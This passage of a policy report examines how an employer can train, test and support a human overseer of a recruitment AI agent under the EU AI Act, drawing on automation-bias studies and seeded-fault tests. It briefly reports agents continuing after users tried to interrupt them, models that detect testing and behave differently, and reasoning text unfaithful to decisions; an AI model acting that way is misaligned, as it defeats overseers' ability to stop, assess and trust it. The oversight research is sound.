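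Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, has updated its advice to reflect the new wording. Its *AI literacy* says that companies don't need standardised courses, external certificates or an AI officer. It advises them to find out who uses which systems and with what risks, design measures to match, and then record, evaluate and update those measures. It suggests teaching the basics of AI first, then the company's own systems, and then training people for particular roles. The overseer of a recruitment agent needs all three stages, and most of her preparation belongs in the last one.

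The Bundesnetzagentur also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. If a wrongly rejected applicant sues the employer under national law, the court may therefore ask how the employer trained its staff, even though Article 4 does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What the overseer has to be able to do

The Act doesn't define the "necessary competence". In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) has to be read with Article 14, which makes the five abilities in Article 14(4) the natural starting point. Interface similarly proposes that overseers of high-risk systems should be able to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and drift, detect bias, know when and how to intervene, and distinguish high-risk uses from prohibited ones.

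For the recruitment agent, these general abilities become the following tasks. Some depend mainly on what the officer has learned, while others depend on the tools, time or authority she is given.

| What the officer must be able to do | Depends mainly on | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read "No match" as a search that found nothing, not as proof that no certificate exists | Teaching | Practice with real traces |
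| Explain what a score of 42 measures and which mistakes the agent tends to make | Teaching | A provider that has disclosed both |
| Judge whether a foreign forklift licence meets the job requirements | Teaching | Experience in recruitment, which takes years to acquire |
| Recognise rejections that may amount to discrimination | Teaching and tools | Some equality law, and figures broken down by group |
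| Check which documents an applicant attached | Tools | Access to the attachments |
| Notice that the agent treats career gaps more harshly than it did in March | Tools | Saved notes and a way to rerun old cases |
| Halt the agent and find the unfinished applications | Tools and teaching | A working stop function and some rehearsal |
| Read a doubtful case before the email leaves | Time | A delay on outgoing emails and enough hours |
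| Overturn a rejection that the hiring manager supports | Authority | A written right to decide |
| Suspend the agent on the busiest day of the year | Authority | Protection from blame for the delay |

The employer can use the list to decide what to fix first. If the officer can't open the attachments, the employer should ask the provider for access before booking a course.

Interface recommends that employers document an assessment of each overseer's competence and review it at least once a year, or whenever the system changes. But no one has a well-validated test of this competence. Interface cites a systematic review that found the validated AI literacy scales were built for students and the general population. Interface therefore advises against certificates for now, because they could become a formality and encourage untested courses. A high score on a general test would also be weak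 evidence that an overseer knows the weaknesses of a particular agent.

### Choosing someone who knows the work

An employer could give the job to an experienced recruiter who knows little about AI or to a technician who knows little about recruitment. The recruiter is usually the better choice because she can judge a CV herself and compare her judgement with the agent's output, but experience offers only partial protection.

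The clearest figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

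*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller benefit in education. It compared decisions about tutoring made by tutors and by people recruited online. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors went wrong 66% of the time and the other participants 75.5%. When the AI also explained its label in text, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This is worrying for anyone who plans to show an experienced recruiter the agent's reasoning, although an explanation of a tutoring label may affect people differently from a long reasoning trace.

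Some knowledge of AI may also help. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who called themselves "extremely familiar". The study doesn't show that a course would have the same effect, since clinicians who seek out knowledge of machine learning may differ in other ways.

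### Doctors who had taken a course

The most relevant experiments on training involve doctors who, like the officer, receive a plausible recommendation about a person and have to decide whether the evidence supports it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial that tested whether trained doctors would notice a model's mistakes. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

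Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who also received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because these averages include sound recommendations and doctors who ignored the model, a flawed recommendation probably had a larger effect on a doctor who read it than the averages show.

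In the trial, people with medical degrees still showed a substantial automation bias after 20 hours of training that included practice in critical evaluation. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The participants also had more than 12 minutes for each case, while the officer has five for each rejection.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a more favourable trial, also in Pakistan, completed by 58 doctors trained to use language models. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4%, while those limited to conventional resources scored 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time. The researchers conclude that doctors need AI education, but the trial supports this only indirectly, because both groups had been trained and differed only in access to the model.

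The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. Trained people can therefore fail to get the full benefit of good advice, as well as accept bad advice. Oversight also serves purposes that an average diagnostic score doesn't measure, such as stopping a recruitment agent that has started to penalise parental leave, so this result isn't enough reason for an employer to let the agent decide alone.

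### Short lessons and warnings

Most companies will offer their staff something much shorter than a 20-hour course. Puppart and Aru tested a lesson that took about four minutes to read. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

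| | Longer lesson | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored a correct answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the one in the second row is statistically significant. Pupils who read the longer lesson made the wrong choice about ChatGPT's advice in about 43% of puzzles, compared with about 38% for the others. Yet those who read the longer lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The lesson made them more suspicious but not much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

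General suspicion would do more damage in hiring than in this experiment, because the agent is right far more often. Suppose the officer reviews all 2,700 rejections in a month, of which 54 are wrong. If a lesson changed her behaviour as much as it changed the pupils', she would correct about four more wrong rejections but overturn about 470 more sound ones, and the employer would interview hundreds of unqualified people. A trained recruiter would hardly react this strongly, but the example shows why a course has to teach her which cases to doubt.

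Warnings have had mixed results. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, participants classified images with the help of an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to their German research centre, TRR 318. Puppart and Aru cite three earlier studies with better results. Chiang and Yin found that people over-relied on an AI less after reading a short warning that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. Bo and colleagues found that reminders to verify a language model's answers reduced both kinds of mistake, and so did a five-minute lesson in a study by Morrill and Noetel.

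Chiang and Yin's warning told people when the AI was likely to fail, which may explain why it worked better than a general call for scepticism. An equivalent warning for the officer would be "The agent often misses certificates with unusual file names" rather than "AI can make mistakes". The experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, which could also explain the difference in results.

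*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of younger pupils, found modest benefits from a longer and more practical lesson. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 of 116 middle-school pupils attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they fail and how to question them. In a later science task, the trained pupils asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest, and judged more accurately whether the answers were correct. The workshop taught a habit that pupils could apply at once, and an officer could similarly learn to open the attachments whenever a trace contains "No match".

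### Judging one's own accuracy

An overseer also has to know when her own judgement is unreliable, so that she can take more time or ask a colleague. AI literacy does not necessarily help with this.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study found the same pattern in 452 people who could earn money by assessing themselves accurately.

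This result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course would make the officer overconfident. The researchers also measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own abilities. Someone who tends to overrate herself may claim both high AI literacy and a high test score, which would produce the correlation even if knowledge had no effect. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests another explanation in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a report from the Finnish research institute HIIT, which is that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI. An officer who can explain how a neural network learns may still not know that the agent misreads file names.

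Questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether a course worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the role of a language model scored 55.2 on a literacy scale, and a control group scored 51.4. The trained group did better on understanding data and AI concepts, but not significantly better on recognising persuasion by AI. An employer that looked only at the total would have concluded that every skill had improved. In the school workshop, too, pupils' confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it.

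In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), giving people feedback on their own thinking did not make them significantly better at predicting how many of six test questions they had answered correctly. The experiment randomly divided 704 people among five conditions, including one that gave this feedback while they used an AI assistant. The feedback did make people hand less of their thinking over to the assistant. Participants tended to underestimate themselves, so overconfidence is not inevitable when people work with AI.

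In every condition of the same experiment, people were on average more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. When a correct and a wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person had been more confident in the correct one about 70 to 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. The officer's doubts about a case are therefore some evidence that she has judged it wrongly. The employer could ask her to mark the rejections she is unsure about and have a second recruiter read them, although this would miss the cases in which she is confident but wrong.

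### Combining training with better tools

Some aids might help a trained person more than further lessons. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one in a later randomised trial with 72 doctors. According to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the doctors had completed at least ten hours of training on language models. They diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light whose colour depended on the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families.

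Doctors who saw both the traffic light and the general accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than doctors who saw neither. No doctors saw only one, so the trial can't show which of the two raised the scores. The errors were also planted, and three other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves, so the provider should test such a light on the agent's real mistakes.

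The order in which the officer sees information matters too. Researchers at Columbia University found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own opinion. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the effect was particularly strong when doctors saw a language model's explanation first. The provider could therefore show the officer the CV and the job requirements, ask for her verdict, and only then reveal the agent's score. She would still know that the agent wanted to reject the applicant, because only rejections reach her. Mixing in some applications that the agent had accepted would remove that clue, but she would have more to read.

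All these experiments concern advice on a single question, and none involves an agent that has already taken dozens of steps. Anthropic's test, in which most people approved a dangerous command, involved an agent but did not compare trained people with untrained ones. The gains from a workshop or a traffic light may therefore not carry over in full to someone reading 40-step traces.

### What to teach, and what teaching cannot supply

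The evidence favours a short general introduction followed by much longer practice on the agent the officer will oversee. The employer and the provider could build her course from the following parts:

- what the agent's score measures, which tools it uses and which mistakes the provider has found;
- guided reading of traces from finished cases, with an explanation afterwards of what she missed and what she wrongly doubted;
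- enough equality law to recognise a suspicious pattern and know whom to ask about it;
- rehearsals of stopping the agent, taking over unfinished applications and correcting a rejection;
- recording the reasons for her decisions.

The practice cases should include many sound rejections, so that the officer doesn't learn to object to everything. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot of similar training, in which medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot built for the exercise. The officer will need further training whenever the provider changes the model, because a new model may make different mistakes, such as misreading dates instead of overlooking certificates.

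Even an excellent course only improves how an overseer uses the evidence she has. She can learn to distrust an unexplained "not confirmed" from another company's agent and to phone the applicant, but she can't learn from a course which register that agent searched.

Training overseers cannot make the agent's reasoning text faithful to how the agent reached its decision. A good course would teach them to use the text only as a source of leads and to ask for reruns of suspicious cases, but the provider has to make those reruns possible.

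Training also does little to make up for a lack of time. If practice let her judge a rejection in four minutes instead of five, reviewing all 2,700 would still take 180 hours, more than a full working month. An employer that gives her 20 hours a month for a job that takes 74 has not given her the "necessary support", however well it has trained her.

Authority is easier to provide, but many employers may overlook it. The employer should state in writing that the overseer may overturn a rejection without the hiring manager's consent and halt the agent without asking first. It should also name a trained deputy, since the agent will keep sending rejections while she is on holiday.

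### A law that asks for awareness

The experiments matter legally because Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it should focus on awareness. Psychologists explain automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, and its causes include tiredness, workload, task complexity, the design of the display and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

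Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to notify. The provider of the recruitment agent might display "Beware of over-relying on this system" and do nothing more. They argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that make over-reliance less likely, because Article 14(1) demands effective oversight. They also conclude that, under Article 26(2), employers share this duty for the causes they control, such as workload.

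Point (b) alone can fairly be read as requiring awareness rather than prevention, since the legislators chose the word "aware". A warning on the screen might therefore satisfy it, but the provider would need further measures to meet Article 14's general requirement of effective oversight. The trial with flawed recommendations supports Laux and Ruschemeier on the facts, because many of the doctors made errors by following the model's output even though they had learned to evaluate such output critically.

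The law names over-reliance but not the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider may therefore try to protect itself by encouraging overseers to distrust the system too much. They accept that legislators may have preferred human errors to machine errors, but the employer and the people affected then bear the consequences. The Estonian pupils who ignored correct answers show that even a well-meant lesson can make people too distrustful.

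Enforcement would also be difficult. One wrong decision can't prove automation bias, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the agent. An authority would need many decisions, or an experiment that recreated her working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too expensive in most cases. They think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the training material, the display and the timing of her decisions. If the log shows that she confirmed 200 rejections at four seconds each, an expert could infer that she was not reading them, whatever courses she had attended.

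Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider considers a hiring system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer sees the figures and accepts the result. She may have trusted the system too much, or she may have reasonably decided that a difference of one invitation proves nothing in so small a group. The provider's threshold wouldn't settle the question under EU discrimination law, because courts look at the context and have relied less on statistics.

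Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep up with what works. Such a reference would have helped here, because the traffic light trial appeared only after legislators had written Article 14. But it would also leave a small software company to decide which of several conflicting experiments applies to its recruitment agent.

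## Testing whether the oversight works

The employer can document that the human resources officer is the agent's overseer, can view its traces and has completed a course. An inspector could confirm all of this and still not know whether she would notice when the agent wrongly rejects someone.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing for compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for instance, whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or testers can have overseers work with the system for a set time and record whether the overseers detect and correct wrong outputs.

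A checklist is cheap and will reveal if an agent has no stop button. But its answers would be the same if the officer approved every rejection unread. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it in hindsight. Tests with people need more money and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest adding such a test where a checklist gives no clear result. A checklist will rarely show whether an overseer catches an agent's mistakes, so the employer should plan a test from the start.

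### What to measure

| Measure | What the employer records |
|---|---|
| Faults caught | Wrong rejections that the officer marks as wrong |
| Time to notice | How long a fault lasts before she reacts, and how many rejections go out meanwhile |
| Correct interventions | Faults that she also puts right |
| Wrong interventions | Sound rejections that she overturns, and needless stops |
| Harm remaining | Applicants who are still wrongly rejected after she has finished |

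The employer needs all five, because an officer who overturned every rejection would catch every fault but also overturn any correct rejections. An officer who sends a faulty case back to the agent has caught the fault, but she has corrected it only if the agent then gets the case right.

Time matters more with agents than with software that only gives advice. If the recruitment agent's search tool breaks at nine and the officer notices at eleven, about 32 rejections have already gone out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, found that users could intervene only late or not at all in 54 of 60 cases. Because the study collected failures, its figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It also found that in 17 of 42 cases, the interaction continued after users tried to interrupt it. A test should therefore confirm that the agent stopped,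 not only that the officer pressed the button.

### A test with seeded faults

AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends a "forced error" mode, which is an official version of such a test. The deployer would run it before putting the system into use and later as a training exercise. In one of the agency's examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The guide doesn't include a recommended number of errors or a pass mark, so the provider and the employer have to choose both.

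For the recruitment agent, they could run the test in seven steps:

1. They list the mistakes that would harm applicants, such as overlooked certificates, misread dates and penalties for parental leave.
2. They prepare 200 invented applications that the agent has rejected, each with a full trace. In 160 the rejection is sound, and in 40 it rests on a seeded fault.
3. Two experienced recruiters judge each case separately, and the testers drop or rewrite any case on which the two disagree.
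4. The employer writes down the results it will accept before anyone takes the test.
5. The officer reviews the cases in a copy of the system, with her usual display and her usual five minutes per case. She does not know how many faults there are. The 200 cases take about 17 hours, so she does them over several weeks.
6. On one of those days, the testers break the search tool in the copy and time how long she takes to stop the agent.
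7. The testers go through the results with her, fix the causes of her mistakes and later repeat the test with new cases.

The third step is harder when the possible fault is unfairness. An overlooked certificate is plainly a mistake, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. The testers can avoid part of this problem by preparing pairs of applications that differ only in a period of parental leave. If the agent accepts one and rejects the other, the testers can count the different treatment as a fault without deciding how good the candidate is.

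### From the score to the applicants

Suppose the officer catches 30 of the 40 faults, a rate of 75%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 60% to 86%.

If 2% of the month's 2,700 rejections are wrong, 54 people have been unfairly rejected. The officer can read every rejection or only a random 5%. The table's figures hold if she catches real faults as often as seeded ones and corrects each one she catches.

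| | Full review | Random 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections read | 2,700 | 135 |
| Hours a month | 225 | 11 |
| Wrong rejections corrected | About 40 | About 2 |
| Wrong rejections remaining | About 14 | About 52 |
| Chance of finding at least one | Almost 100% | About 87% |

In most months, the employer would learn from the sample that the agent is rejecting people wrongly. But the sample protects almost none of those people. Each has a 5% chance of being included and, if included, a 75% chance that the officer notices the mistake, or slightly under 4% overall. The sample helps the others only if the officer's discovery leads someone to search for the same mistake in the remaining cases.

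The calculation also depends on the assumed 2%, which can't be estimated from a seeded test because the testers decide how many faults to include. Estimating the real figure requires experienced recruiters to reassess a random sample of real rejections. If they find three mistakes in 135 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 6.3%, or about 20 to 170 wrong rejections a month. The employer may therefore know its officer's catch rate fairly well but have only a rough idea of how many people the process harms.

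Even a low error rate on sound rejections can produce many wrong interventions, because sound rejections are much more common than wrong ones. If the officer overturns eight of the 160 sound rejections in the test, her error rate on them is 5%. In a full review of a month's cases, she would overturn about 132 sound rejections along with the 40 wrong ones, so more than three in four of her interventions would be mistakes. The employer may accept this, since an unnecessary interview does less harm than an unfair rejection, but it should know the proportion before deciding.

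### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. The experiment recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if the applicant they had chosen did well.

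About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

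The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, yet its bias still influenced the outcome. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An employer therefore can't use a high number of overrides as proof that its oversight works.

A catch rate could hide the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 40 seeded faults affect men and 20 affect women. If the officer corrects all of the men's cases and 10 of the women's, she scores 75%, but her corrections have created a new inequality. The employer should compare results by group before and after she intervenes.

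The experiment used a simple prediction model and pairs of applicants, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Thirteen participants also took part in interviews and workshops. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which a seeded-fault test would provide.

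### Experiments with people who supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a seeded-fault test of agent oversight. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. The instructions warned everyone that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

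Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Few of them were idle. They carried out at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the wrong one:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
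| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example supplied with the task could not reveal the error, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would have. If the officer reread a trace that contains "No match", that would be equivalent to rerunning the example.

Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting failure. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator. They took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An employer will learn more from checking how long its officer spends on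 each case and what she opens than from asking whether she feels in control.

Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised more of the defects in the second half, though they did not check more often. Testing may therefore improve oversight as well as measure it, but practice could explain part of the gain.

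*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three experiments in which a human supervisor and several AI agents checked one another's work. The supervisor detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, and also made mistakes, once stating that the team had collected no data when the files were already on disk. The agents corrected some of the remaining errors themselves, both their own and each other's. They often found problems in code and logs, while the supervisor checked whether the results made physical sense. An employer that tests only the officer may therefore underestimate how many errors the whole arrangement catches, so it should also run the test with the AI monitor switched on.

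### Green's critique and the evidence since

Doubts about human oversight are older than the Act. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let vendors and agencies shift blame onto the staff who operate the algorithms.

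Much of the later evidence supports him. The Joint Research Centre found that oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Other findings count against a sweeping version of his argument. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which several agent systems performed better with a person involved than alone. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the 71 silent defects, but all 71 would have gone through without a reviewer. Doctors who saw warnings about doubtful AI advice also did better than those who did not. People can evidently catch some errors, and more under good conditions, so each arrangement has to be tested to see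 whether it is reliable enough.

Green's proposed remedy fits this evidence. He wanted government agencies to justify in writing why they needed an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before an agency could use the algorithm. Under his proposal, human oversight could not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights. The AI Act adopts part of this idea by requiring providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it does not require public approval.

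### What a test can miss

A provider that designs its own test seeded with faults could raise its score considerably by choosing obvious ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Someone outside the provider should therefore design some of the faults. The test will still contain only faults that somebody thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most deployers could not afford to test them reliably. Complaints from real applicants can reveal kinds of mistake that no tester has considered.

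The test also makes faults unusually common. In the example, a fifth of the test cases contain a fault, compared with 2% of real rejections. An officer who keeps finding faults has good reason to keep looking. At the real rate, a test with 40 faults would need 2,000 cases and take 167 hours of the officer's time.

Attention can fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people, but it fits Baum and colleagues' account of long monitoring work, in which attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. A one-hour test in the morning, when people are fresh, would miss this, so the employer should place some faults late in the day and some after long runs of correct cases.

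People who know they are being tested may also check more carefully. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected "a trap in the questions" after seeing the first results and checked more thoroughly from then on. AESIA's restriction to test environments makes this hard to avoid, because the officer can usually tell that she is working in a copy. The employer can at least compare how she handles test cases and real ones. If she spends five minutes on each test case and 40 seconds on each real one, her test score is a poor measure of her daily work.

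The agent may also behave differently in real use than in evaluations, according to research cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and an agent's behaviour can drift after its assessment. Seeded faults show how the officer handles the mistakes in the test, but finding out whether the agent still makes those mistakes requires reviews of real cases.

### What the Act requires, and who checks the result

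Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including the human oversight requirement in Article 14. Providers must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

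Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate this without having people try. A provider could argue that it only has to test the machine, by showing that the stop button works and the display is accurate, and no court has decided whether that is enough.

A probabilistic threshold would be more demanding than a simple pass mark. Suppose the provider requires the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate to lie above 70%. The officer who caught 30 out of 40 faults, or 75%, would fail because her interval starts at 60%. At a 75% catch rate, the provider would need about 320 seeded faults to pass. It could get these by combining tests from eight customers, although their officers and working conditions would differ.

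The provider must then complete the conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does this alone for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment. It follows the procedure reproduced in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, in which it verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Annex VI does not mention a test with overseers.

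Outside bodies have a larger role in two other areas. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must take part in assessing a biometric system if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. AI in products covered by Annex I follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, rewrote the paragraph on these products but did not change the rule that lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems.

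A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. After a substantial modification, the provider should also repeat the test with overseers, because they may have learned to find mistakes that the agent no longer makes.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. The toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 into questions for providers of recruitment systems, including how often someone monitors the system and how the provider deals with automation bias. The questions help a provider collect evidence, but the toolkit has not yet been evaluated empirically.

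A provider cannot test the employer's own officer before it has sold the agent, and no article expressly requires the employer to run a seeded-fault test. But a good result would help the employer show that the officer is competent to oversee the agent, as Article 26(2) requires.

Under Article 43(6), the European Commission can require outside assessment for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III that providers now assess themselves. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether the notified bodies that would do the outside assessments have enough capacity. Results from seeded-fault tests would be useful evidence for that decision, but the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI does not require providers to publish any.

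## What to do when oversight falls short

Suppose the human resources officer catches only 12 of the 40 seeded faults in her test. The employer now knows its oversight doesn't work, but the right remedy depends on why she missed the other 28. The options below are ordered from mildest to most severe.

| Finding | Remedy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the right cases but can't see what is wrong | Fix the record or the display | Provider |
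| She recognises faults, but the emails have already gone | Add an approval point | Provider and employer |
| The agent does harm through an action it doesn't need | Remove the permission | Provider or employer |
| The faults cluster in one kind of case | Narrow the intended purpose | Provider |
| She accepts the agent's verdicts despite a clear record and enough time | Use a fixed workflow for rejections and let a person decide | Provider |
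| Applicants are at risk now and no remedy is ready | Suspend the agent | Employer |
| Nobody can tell whether the agent still behaves as assessed | Keep it off the market | Provider |

The companies don't have to try these in order. If applicants are already missing out on jobs because of a fault, the employer should suspend the agent first and discuss the display afterwards.

A new display costs less than extra staff, but it will not help an officer who has 40 seconds for each case. The log of what she opened can help the employer distinguish a poor display from too little time. If she opened the attachments and still missed the certificate, the employer should look at her workload and training before asking for a better display.

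To decide which permissions to remove, the provider needs a list of everything the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues consider an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people to be the provider's basic compliance task. The provider can then remove permission for any action the job doesn't require.

If most of the faults involve foreign licences, the provider could narrow the agent's purpose to exclude jobs that require a licence. It would have to change all its documents to match, not only the manual, and program the agent to pass applications for those jobs to a recruiter. The agent would still be high-risk, because it would still screen applicants.

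The last row follows from Nannini and colleagues' conclusion about untraceable behavioural drift. A provider whose agent drifts in this way may still be able to sell a modified version. If the drift comes from the agent's notes on past decisions, the provider can remove the notes and reassess the agent.

### A redesigned recruitment agent

In a fixed workflow, programmers set the order of the steps in advance, and no model chooses what happens next. The provider could rebuild the recruitment agent around one:

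1. Ordinary software collects the CV and all attachments, and lists every file by name, including any it can't read.
2. The agent notes which passage or document bears on each job requirement, or writes "nothing found". It gives no score and no recommendation.
3. The officer reads the file, decides, and records a reason for each rejection.
4. Mail software sends the rejection after her decision. The agent has no login for it.

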